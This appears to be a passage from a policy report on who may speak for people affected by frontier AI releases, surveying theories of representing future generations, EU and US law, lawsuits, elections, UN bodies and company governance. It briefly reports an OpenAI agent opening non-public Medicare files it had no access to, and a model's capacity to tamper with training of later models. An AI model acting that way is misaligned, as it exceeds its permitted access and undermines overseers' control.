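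### Trustees of later people's power to decide

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful test of what a proxy for future generations might have done if there had been one before the launch, because such a model could tamper with the training of later ones.

Thompson's own proposal is *democratic trusteeship*, in which living people act as trustees of the democratic process for those who come later. In the less demanding version, they must leave later citizens at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as they have. Thompson adapts this from John Locke's rule that anyone who takes land must leave "enough and as good" for others. The more demanding version would have each generation give its successors as much control as it can without reducing its own.

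A trustee in the Astra case would have asked whether the release could leave later citizens less able to govern themselves. The trustee would also have asked whether people could detect the tampering and, if they found it years later, whether they could still withdraw the models it had corrupted. Thompson suggests giving trustees the power to require a government to publish a "posterity impact statement" justifying any harm to future democratic capacities. The government would have to show that its action is necessary to carry out the will of current citizens and that no less restrictive course is available at reasonable cost. He also suggests letting trustees temporarily halt a government action while an independent court reviews their challenge.

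Thompson designed these powers for use against governments and offers them as speculative examples. Lawmakers would have to extend them before trustees could use them against OpenAI. Even then, a trustee would have no grounds to object to a model that helped criminals rob banks, unless the thefts were bad enough to threaten democratic government, so other people would have to raise that danger.

This narrow mandate suits the danger of lock-in well because the trustee is there to protect later people's ability to change course, which lock-in takes away. The trustee does not need to know who those people will be or what they will want.

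Trusteeship can also guide decisions that shape future people's values, where asking what those people would approve of fails. Baumann imagines a world divided between a Red ideology and a Blue one, either of which could permanently defeat the other. Whichever side wins, later generations grow up with its ideology and approve of its victory, so their approval would justify either outcome. A democratic trustee would oppose both outcomes, because each would prevent later people from choosing.

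The AI safety researcher Nate Soares makes a similar case in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022). He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago. People today would see that as a disaster, and people 2,000 years from now may think the same of our values.

If later people are left free to decide, they may decide badly. Baumann warns that they could be less compassionate than we are and use their greater resources to cause more suffering. He also observes that we can represent only future beings capable of making moral choices, so animals might fare no better than they do now. Thompson would accept some limits on later majorities, but only those that keep them competent to decide.

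Extinction is harder to fit into trusteeship. Thompson assumes that future citizens will exist and belong to a democratic state. If nobody survives, there are no later citizens to lose control of anything or to be left "enough and as good". A trustee of the democratic process could have a duty to keep people alive because the process needs them, but that makes survival valuable only as a means to democracy, which seems backwards. The alternative is that the trustee owes something to people who might have existed, which brings back the dispute about merely possible people.

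The two dangers can also call for opposite policies. A government with sweeping surveillance powers might be better at preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI system, but it might also be harder to remove. A trustee concerned only with democratic capacity could easily underrate the benefit of preventing catastrophe. Where extinction is at stake, someone must also argue for survival, and people alive today have good reason to do so for their own sake.

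### Whom would future people accept?

Thompson is mainly concerned with what a proxy should protect, while Byskov and Hyams ask who the proxy should be in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* They adjust Saward's account with a *hypothetical acceptance criterion*. This requires legitimate representatives of future generations to be willing and able to represent their interests in a way we can reasonably expect those generations would approve of if they could.

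Byskov and Hyams compare representing future people to making medical decisions for an unconscious patient. A relative who consents on the patient's behalf must work out what the patient would have agreed to, rather than choose the treatment the relative prefers. The comparison has a weakness, because the relative usually knows the patient and can remember past conversations, while nobody has met people who do not yet exist.

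Byskov and Hyams also acknowledge an objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin that imaginary agreement adds nothing to an argument. If an arrangement is fair, its fairness justifies it, whether or not we imagine people agreeing to it. Byskov and Hyams take no side, because their practical advice is the same if the real test is fair consideration of future people's interests.

That advice consists of two further criteria. The *epistemic* criterion requires a representative to have relevant experience, because scientific advisers can supply data but not knowledge of what it is like to live through a drought. The *motivational* criterion requires a real commitment to representing future people fairly. Ambitious people can fake this commitment, so Byskov and Hyams would not rely on what candidates say about themselves. They cite psychological research in which similar experiences often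 led to empathy, and empathy to a willingness to help. Both criteria therefore favor people whom climate change has already harmed.

For GPT-6.2 Astra, the choice is less clear. Patients whose hospital has lost its computers in a cyberattack know something about one possible future, and people who have lived under a dictatorship know something about lock-in. But the more severe the harm, the less it resembles anything living people have experienced. Nobody has lived through a permanent loss of control over AI, and extinction would leave no survivors to consult. Climate change, by contrast, will bring more of the droughts and floods that people already know.

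Choosing victims also assumes that harm is what matters most about the release. A patient with an incurable disease has as much in common with future patients as a cyberattack victim has with future victims, and might urge OpenAI to launch sooner. Byskov and Hyams wrote about climate change, and could reasonably assume its effects would be harmful. For AI, a fair panel would also need people who know from experience what harm a delay can do.

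They also answer the worry that people now in difficulty would favour quick relief, such as aid funded by debt that later generations must repay. They think the two groups' interests usually coincide, because reducing inequality now also leaves later generations better able to cope. That is plausible for climate policy, but less certain when a company can offer today's cyberattack victims free security software in return for their support.

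The criterion also faces Baumann's Red and Blue problem. People who grew up under a locked-in regime might gladly accept the regime's own spokesman. Baumann suggests also considering their well-being and whether they formed their judgements freely. Approval is then only part of the criterion, much as Dworkin would predict.

### Consideration without representation

Some philosophers agree that we must take future people's interests into account but deny that democracy requires us to represent them, or at least to give them votes. In a chapter of *Representing the Absent*, edited by Ruiz Fabri, Rosoux and Donati (2023), Rudolf Schuessler and Fritz Gillerke defend the more moderate view that proxies for future people should be allowed to speak in political debates but not to vote. They argue that people have a right to vote only if they are subject to a state's laws, cannot legally escape them,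 and depend on the state for basic concerns such as security and welfare. In their view, future citizens do not share these burdens equally with the living, because they can later repeal a law whose burdens the living have already borne.

For example, if proxies voted to hold back a medical AI model for 20 years, people born in 2100 would get a safer model and still have its cures, but many people who are ill today would die before its release. Schuessler and Gillerke worry especially about the poor, who would have to argue against both living people who oppose social spending and proxies who have no direct interest in it.

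*Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, by Ludvig Beckman in the same book, goes further. It argues that including people in decisions adds nothing to democratic legitimacy unless they also share control over the constitution, the rules that settle what they may decide. A colony may hold free elections, but it is not a democracy if a foreign power determines which matters its parliament can decide. Beckman compares the requirements of legitimacy to numbers multiplied together, so that if one is zero, the total is zero. A proxy for future people would therefore add to legitimacy only if it gave them a share of constitutional power, and it is hard to see how people who do not exist could have one.

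On this view, a hearing about GPT-6.2 Astra would not have made the decision more democratic towards future people, because OpenAI would still have controlled which questions came up. Even without conferring legitimacy, the hearing would have made later people safer if a proxy had asked a question about tampering that the company's staff had missed.

In a later article, *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future* (Beckman, 2025), he rejects one common argument against proxies. The philosopher Axel Gosseries holds that relations between generations cannot meet the demands of democratic legitimacy, because future people cannot authorize today's decisions. Beckman replies that a claim to represent people can sometimes be legitimate without their authorization. But he doubts whether the demands of democratic legitimacy apply between generations at all. They apply when some people govern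 others, and governing people takes more than imposing a burden on them. It requires actual authority over them, which he thinks one generation is unlikely ever to have over another.

Ordinary laws partly support Beckman's argument, because each new generation must keep enforcing them. Some philosophers answer that the dead can still rule indirectly, through judges and police who treat an old constitution as binding. AI could strengthen that answer considerably. If a ruling group built systems that enforced its orders without human officials, later people could not end its rule simply by refusing to cooperate. Beckman's argument is therefore much stronger for the release of a product with unpredictable side effects than for a decision that would create such a system.

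Asking companies merely to consider the future also has a practical weakness. OpenAI can say that it took later generations into account when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, and no one has the job of checking. Setälä distinguishes *misrepresentation* of future people, which means getting their interests wrong, from *negligence*, which means failing to give those interests proper weight even when everyone understands them. A duty to consider future people invites negligence if no one presses companies to fulfill it. Giving a proxy the right to speak and to demand an answer would help, and Schuessler and Gillerke's objection to votes does not rule this out.

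### Whose views would the proxies express?

Proxies may present their own opinions as those of the unborn. Setälä notes that people have invoked future generations for aims as different as keeping the planet habitable and restoring an empire. Baumann observes that it is easy to claim one's own political programme is good for future generations, since they cannot contradict anyone. In a dispute over a release, the developer could say that future people want cures as soon as possible, its critics could say that future people want caution, and both might be sincere.

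In his essay, Soares says he would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration to manage the arrival of AI that matches human abilities. Since none exists, he thinks a small group may have to take drastic action to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the group should then avoid imposing its own values and hand the future over to a process that allows moral growth. He calls the situation an "enormous moral hazard" but is reassured that the serious researchers he knows care about equality and moral humility. This gives people outside the group little protection, because they would have to trust its members to give power back and to judge when to do so.

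One reply is to give proxies a narrow job. A trustee who may speak only about later people's capacity to govern themselves has less room to bring in personal opinions about taxes or religion. Thompson cites studies in which a role's requirements changed the attitudes of the people who held it, though some of those changes were for the worse. Limiting the proxies' power also helps. Thompson's trustees can challenge and delay a decision, but they cannot overrule the government by themselves. He thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much.

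Setälä has more confidence in open argument among people with different interests. She recommends panels of randomly chosen citizens who question experts and weigh competing claims about the future, possibly alongside members whose task is to speak for later generations. She describes an exercise by Hara and colleagues in which half of the participants played future people and dressed for the part. This changed the group's priorities and exposed conflicts between generations. The people playing these roles were still living people imagining the future, but others in the room could challenge what they imagined.

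Discussion is better at correcting mistakes than at overcoming self-interest. Setälä warns that participants may give little weight to a claim made on behalf of future people if it conflicts with what most of them want, and a friendly group can reinforce its members' shared bias towards the present. Panels of this kind would be less likely than a single spokesperson to misrepresent future people, but might still neglect them.

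In *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on representing future generations in climate policy, Lawrence and Reder (2025) support proxies and call for collective experiments with new forms of representation. For frontier AI, such experiments could start with powers that are easy to take back, such as a right to see the evidence before a release and to receive a public answer. A proxy who used those powers to promote a private cause would waste some of a company's time, while one with a veto could keep a useful medicine from people who are already ill. No future voter could remove that proxy from office.

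## What channels do law and public institutions give the affected?

A law or an institution would have to guarantee any right to see the evidence before a release and to get a public answer. As of December 2026, the main AI laws in the European Union and the United States give ordinary people no formal procedure for contesting or delaying the release of a particular model. European regulators can restrict a release. Otherwise, people depend on what companies publish, lawsuits that are hard to bring, and their votes.

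### The EU AI Act

The strongest public power over releases belongs to the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act, it may request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model (European Commission, *Article 93*). A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to a Commission guide, the rules apply to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so they cover OpenAI.

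The Commission acts through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to help, and demand access to the model and its source code. But companies do not need the office's approval to launch a model, so if the office has not found a problem before the launch, it will have to ask for a recall.

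A resident of Lyon worried about Astra could have written to the AI Office, but the office would have had no duty to open a case. The Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority about a breach of its rules. But the Commission supervises general-purpose models, and for these the Act gives "downstream providers", firms that build products on someone else's model, a specific right to complain to the AI Office. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model.

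Model providers have much better access. One of the Act's recitals, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives them the procedural rights that EU product law grants to businesses, including an opportunity to be heard before an authority acts against them. This reasonably protects them from arbitrary decisions, but the Act gives no matching right to people who would be in danger if the authority did nothing.

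More people had a say in the code of practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Nearly 1,000 people and organizations, including companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders, took part in drafting it in 2024 and 2025. An earlier open consultation drew about 430 submissions. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and companies that make the models also had separate workshops with them.

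The drafters listed loss of human control among the risks that signatories must assess, so the consultation covered at least one long-term risk. But it was about general rules, and taking part in 2025 gave nobody a right to comment on Astra in 2026. Most participants were organizations with the staff and expertise to work through several long drafts.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. Two days before the rollout, OpenAI gave notice that Astra was Critical, which was earlier than California required.

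SB 53 gives the public two limited channels. The report on a new model must include a way for people to contact the developer, though the developer has no duty to reply. The state's Office of Emergency Services must let members of the public, as well as developers, report a critical safety incident. This could help someone who notices an attack in progress, but not someone who only expects one.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law for penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own published framework. This makes the company's promises somewhat more binding, though the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes its reasons. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public does not see these summaries, even though people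 outside a company can be affected before a launch, as they were in the Hugging Face break-in.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have come closer than anything now in state law to a test of whether a model should be released at all. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without it that is closer to California's law and relies on published safety plans and incident reports. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. Residents will not be able to sue under the Act.

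Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside checks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) identifies safety audits as Illinois's addition to the transparency plans and incident reports of other states. It also reports that California enacted laws in autumn 2026 to create a process for validating AI auditors. SB 813 grew out of the same idea. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed in 2025 that the state designate private organizations to certify AI models.

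An auditor may find a fault that no resident could have found, which may help residents more than a chance to comment would. But auditors measure a company against a standard. They have no duty to ask people in Chicago whether the standard allows too much risk, and an audit requirement does not by itself let anyone there object to a launch.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the one-page accord, each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unauthorized access to other systems, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all this.

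The accord is voluntary. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. It also lacks a government-appointed auditor and a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly and agree on the standards among themselves. None of the four layers includes customers, people living near data centres or anyone else from outside the companies and the auditing industry.

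CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on dates for some of these steps on 3 December. They are to have an internal team and an auditor by 31 December 2026, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. All of these dates fall after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, so an auditor hired in December may improve the next release decision but cannot affect that one.

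In June 2026, Trump ordered a separate, voluntary system under which federal officials can examine frontier models before release. The framework for these reviews is confidential. On 9 September, a coalition wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Until he does, people outside government can't tell what officials look for or how they respond to what they find.

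The government's testing centre has also become less open. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, part of the Commerce Department, has stopped publishing its research and has no permanent leader. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics fear that politicians or the industry could influence its findings, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

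The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October, may hear from members of the public. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days, until the beginning of February 2027, to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. The consultation is on national policy, and the officials will choose whom to hear.

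### Suing over a future risk

Someone who cannot get a hearing from a company or a regulator might ask a judge to stop a release. In US federal courts, that person must first have *standing*, meaning a personal stake that entitles them to bring the case. A plaintiff has to show three things:

1. **Injury.** The plaintiff has suffered, or is about to suffer, a harm that is real and affects them personally.
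2. **Causation.** The harm can fairly be traced to what the defendant did.
3. **Redress.** A ruling in the plaintiff's favour would probably prevent or repair the harm.

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety advocate in Hawaii, failed this test. In May 2025, Hunt sued OpenAI to keep its products out of the state until it showed it had adequate safety measures. That September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), without deciding whether the products were dangerous.

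The injury requirement was the first obstacle. To grant an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, the court required a threatened injury to be "certainly impending". Hunt's complaint described harms that "could" or "may" happen to jobs, tourism and the Hawaiian language, and the judge italicized such words to show how speculative the harms were. The court also found the harms too general, because Hunt had not explained how they would affect him differently from other residents. His expertise in AI safety did not make up for this.

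He also had trouble showing that a court order would provide redress. Other companies offered comparable systems in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI alone might have left residents in the same danger. Any developer whose competitors offer comparable systems can make this argument.

These requirements are hard to meet for the dangers that matter most here. A catastrophe with a 1% chance, as in the earlier example, would be hard to call "certainly impending". The Supreme Court has in other cases accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, which might help, but it has not said what percentage would be enough. A plaintiff would also struggle to show that the danger was personal, since it is the same for everyone. This counted against the one person who sued in the Hawaii case, although under the all-affected principle a shared danger is a reason to hear everyone who faces it.

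There are good reasons for the rule. Without it, anyone with a strong opinion could ask a judge to overturn a decision that legislators had deliberately left to others. In an earlier case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a judge in California conceded that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". This is harder to accept because the public has no such meeting where it can raise concerns about AI releases.

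Suppose a nurse in Honolulu had tried to stop Astra's launch on 2 September. She would have had to show that an attack on her own records was imminent, that the attack would be attributable to Astra even though a criminal would carry it out, and that the attacker could not use another company's model instead. She probably could not have met any of these requirements in time. If thieves had used Astra to steal her records in October, she would have had a much better case, but it would have been for compensation after the release.

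Privacy cases show that even users can find it hard to sue over what a product might do. Inside Class Actions describes a case in which the plaintiffs complained that Google's Gemini could have accessed sensitive information, but the court wanted to know what it had actually accessed. The court also refused to consider an injunction, partly because the plaintiffs could remove the risk by switching the feature off. People who do not use a model cannot do that, so that reason would not apply to them, but the court's other reasons would.

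Congress could make such cases easier. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's failure to regulate greenhouse gases, even though new rules might do little to slow global warming. Congress had authorized such challenges, and a person with a legal right to a procedure does not have to meet the normal standards for immediacy and redress. The Hawaii court found Hunt's case different because no statute had given him such a right. If Congress required companies to hold a hearing before releasing a Critical model, people with a concrete interest could plausibly sue a company that skipped the hearing, without proving that an attack was about to happen.

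Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that Hunt filed an amended complaint and a new request to block the technology in October 2025.

State courts are another route because federal standing rules do not bind them. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court to stop them from developing more advanced models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* lists the plaintiffs as the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative. The nonprofits rely on California's law against unfair business practices. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance.

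The nonprofits have some advantages over Hunt. They can point to break-ins that have already happened, and by suing five companies they partly answer the objection that a rival would continue anyway. But a private plaintiff under California's unfair practices law must have lost money or property as a result of the practice. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it had to divert staff and resources to respond to a threat to its mission, and the nonprofits may be able to sue on that basis.

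Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* reproduces a press release in which the head of one of the nonprofits calls for a freeze until the American people "have a say and a stake" in AI's future. A judge could order a freeze but could not easily set up a way for the public to have that say. The nonprofits also appointed themselves as representatives, and people waiting for a medical breakthrough might not want them in that role.

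Courts can also be too slow to affect a release. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending on 12 November, five days before GPT-6.2 Astra came out. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring note that other plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to slow development. Those plaintiffs can rely on a federal statute that expressly lets people sue over injury to their business or property, so it may be easier to sue over losses from a delay than over the danger of a release.

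People abroad can sue in a US court if they meet the same tests. People not yet born cannot sue anywhere, although judges in some climate cases have considered their interests.

### Elections

Voters have an indirect say in whether a company releases a model, because they elect the people who could pass a law about it. The US elections of 3 November 2026 showed that many voters cared about AI. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres.

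It is less certain how much AI influenced the result. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash against the governing party. Both may be right, since a voter's decision can have several major factors. The poll also combined AI with data centres, and someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills has not expressed a view on whether OpenAI should release Astra.

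Two groups funded largely by people in the technology industry tried to influence the elections. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and has the support of the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and its chief executive Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million. According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won seats, as did 10 of the 17 backed by Public First.

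Those totals make the side of the industry that wants lighter regulation look more successful than it was, because Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats and lost several of the riskier races it entered. It spent over $4 million on a Republican senator in South Carolina who lost. Its best-known success came in a New York primary in June, where it spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act. Public First had spent $15 million to support him. Spending did not reliably decide races for either side, and it did not always secure a candidate's support on policy. Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules after Leading the Future had spent over $2 million on ads for him.

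Both groups still influenced which candidates voters heard about, and people connected with leading AI developers funded both. Voters could choose between more and less regulation, but much of the advertising on each side came from people with a stake in which companies the rules would favour.

The election result could lead to binding rules. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Wiblin. An AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and he thinks it could get them because several Republican senators also favour action. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Wiblin therefore expects quicker progress on less divisive measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reports. Congress is already considering a more general bill, the FRONTIER Act, which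 would require risk management and outside evaluation.

Any such law will come too late for models released in 2026, but a strict one could also protect people who had no vote, such as people abroad and future generations.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations is where people outside the US and the EU have the best claim to a place. Its General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose 40 members the Assembly confirmed in February 2026. *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (Forster, 2026) describes it as an advisory body that aims to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. The new panel published its first assessment on 1 July.

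The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, met for the first time the following week in Geneva. Governments, scientists and civil society organizations took part. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, co-led the session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the panel is supposed to supply evidence and the Dialogue is supposed to turn it into direction for policymakers.

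Finlay contrasts this with the G7 summit in June, where heads of state sat with technology chief executives. The Geneva meeting included far more countries, and even governments of countries with no AI industry and no seat at the G7 could speak there. But their citizens could take part only through those governments, which they may not have chosen freely, or through an organization with the means to attend. Campaigners want to add a citizens' track.

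Neither body can approve, delay or prohibit a release. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Finlay draws a comparison with aviation, where the agency now known as ICAO, founded by governments in 1944, replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework. The panel and the Dialogue provide no such framework for AI. If the UN panel had concluded on 2 September that Astra was too dangerous to release, it could have published a warning, but no government or company would have had to act on it.

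Still, the panel could help people who cannot test Astra themselves. With an independent assessment, a health ministry in a small country would not have to rely only on the developer's claims. Both bodies can also discuss effects that last for decades, though neither has a member whose job is to represent future people.

### The four tests applied

The table applies the earlier tests to a decision to release a particular model. A channel that does badly on them may still be valuable for setting general rules.

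| Channel | Who may speak? | Before release? | Does the result bind? | People abroad and future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The company; firms that build on the model; expert panel | Possible, but no approval needed | Yes, if the Commission restricts or recalls the model | Protects people in the EU first; no proxy for future people |
| EU code of practice | Organizations and experts who joined the drafting | Only on general rules | Voluntary to sign | Loss of control is a listed risk; no proxy |
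| California SB 53 | Anyone can contact the developer or report an incident | Model report due by launch | Attorney general can seek penalties; no duty to answer the public | No role |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | State officials | Safety plan published in advance | State can seek penalties; residents can't sue | No role |
| California SB 813, Illinois SB 315 | Outside checkers | Depends on when they check | Checks do not give residents a say over a release | No role |
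| White House accord | Company staff, auditors and directors | Possible | No | No role |
| Federal pre-release review | Officials and companies | Yes | No, it is voluntary | No role |
| US courts | People with a personal and imminent injury | Rarely in time | Yes | Foreigners who meet the tests; no unborn plaintiffs |
| US elections | Citizens of voting age | No vote on a release | Only through later laws | No vote |
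| UN panel and Dialogue | Scientists, governments and organizations | No role in a release | No | Most countries can speak; no proxy for future people |

Few people can use the channels that can bind a company, and the more widely available ones are non-binding. The EU comes closest to combining public access with binding power, since the Commission answers to an elected parliament and can order a recall, though an official still has to decide to use that power.

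### The Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The people affected lived far from OpenAI and had no part in its decisions. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. A parliamentary hearing followed in October.

In June and July, an Australian could not have complained to a regulator, sued or written to a member of parliament about the event, because even OpenAI had not yet discovered it. Only better monitoring by the company, or by whoever ran the system that held the files, could have helped at this stage.

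OpenAI knew of the incident from August but did not report it to the Australian government for at least ten days, and perhaps as long as forty. During that time, on 3 September, it began to roll out Astra, its most capable model. Whether the incident should have affected the launch is debatable, but Australian officials had no opportunity to argue that it should.

American law would not have closed this gap. California's 15-day deadline applies only to critical safety incidents, and SB 53 defines these narrowly, mostly in terms of death, injury or catastrophic risk. An agent opening files it should not see may well fall outside that definition. Even a reportable incident would go to a California office that has no duty to tell the Australian government. Reports under the EU's rules on serious incidents likewise go to European authorities.

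After 10 September, Australians had more options. Anyone whose personal information was in the files could complain to the country's privacy regulator. Since June 2025, Australians have also been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy without proving damage, but they have to show that it was intentional or reckless. That could be difficult when an AI agent opened the files and the company found out two months later. Australian law also requires organizations to notify people when a data breach is likely to cause them serious harm, but an organization can only do so once it has reason to suspect a breach.

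The October hearing was the most public of these channels. It was the first opportunity for Australia's elected representatives to question the company in public, and it came about four months after the agent opened the files. Members of parliament could ask on behalf of their voters what the agent had done and why the company had taken until September to tell the government. They could also recommend new laws, such as a deadline for reporting incidents to the government of the country where they happen. They could not undo the agent's access to the files, and Astra had already been on sale for weeks.

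## Do the companies' own governance structures speak for the affected?

The Australians whose Medicare files an OpenAI agent opened had no vote on OpenAI's directors, but the charity that controls the company has a duty to benefit all of humanity, including them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust with a similar purpose. Both bodies choose company directors, and a committee of OpenAI's charity can halt a release. The people these bodies are supposed to benefit have no part in choosing the members of either.

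### What a public benefit corporation owes outsiders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business arm. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue stockholders' profits together with the interests of people "materially affected by the company's conduct" and a public purpose in the company's charter. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

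Patients whose hospital loses its computers in a Claude-assisted attack would seem to be materially affected. But under Delaware law the directors owe them no duty on that basis, and only stockholders can sue over how the directors balance the three interests. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's November 2026 IPO price of $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares, so a pension fund could bring such a case.

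The public benefit corporation form is more useful as protection for cautious directors. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the sale of Twitter as an example. Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to stockholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered other things, and by the same reasoning they can delay a profitable model. Nothing forces them to, however, and experts told La Nación that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

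Companies must also disclose serious risks to people who buy their stock, and buyers can sue if the disclosure misleads them. People who face the same risks without owning stock have no equivalent right. For example, L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes the prospectus in which Anthropic tells investors that AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers are not responsible.

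### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust in 2023 to keep investors' interests from overriding its public purpose. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and that the rules insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a single Class T share, which pays nothing but lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors.

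Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic. Trustees serve one-year terms (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so one who performs badly can lose the seat when the others next vote. Nobody outside the trust has a known right to nominate a candidate or demand a trustee's removal.

On 21 October 2026 the trust had four members and one vacancy. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the members as Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who had just joined. Stubbs said that, "as a grandfather", he wanted AI to serve humanity's long-term benefit. That sounds like a sincere reason to care about later generations, but Byskov and Hyams would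 not rely on a candidate's own account of his motives.

The vacancy arose because Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge who had been a trustee since January, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He rightly gave up his seat before taking the job, and he may do more good inside the company. Still, trustees who might hope for a senior post there have a reason to stay on good terms with management, even if they own no stock.

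Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The trust kept its four board seats, but the founders gained the most power. Before the listing, ordinary stockholders elected two directors and a class of investors elected one. Now the seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the founders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

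Anthropic presents the founders' share as a way to protect its mission from market forces. Its filing called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That may be true of the seven founders, but it is the company's judgement of its own leaders.

### From a trustee's worry to a halted launch

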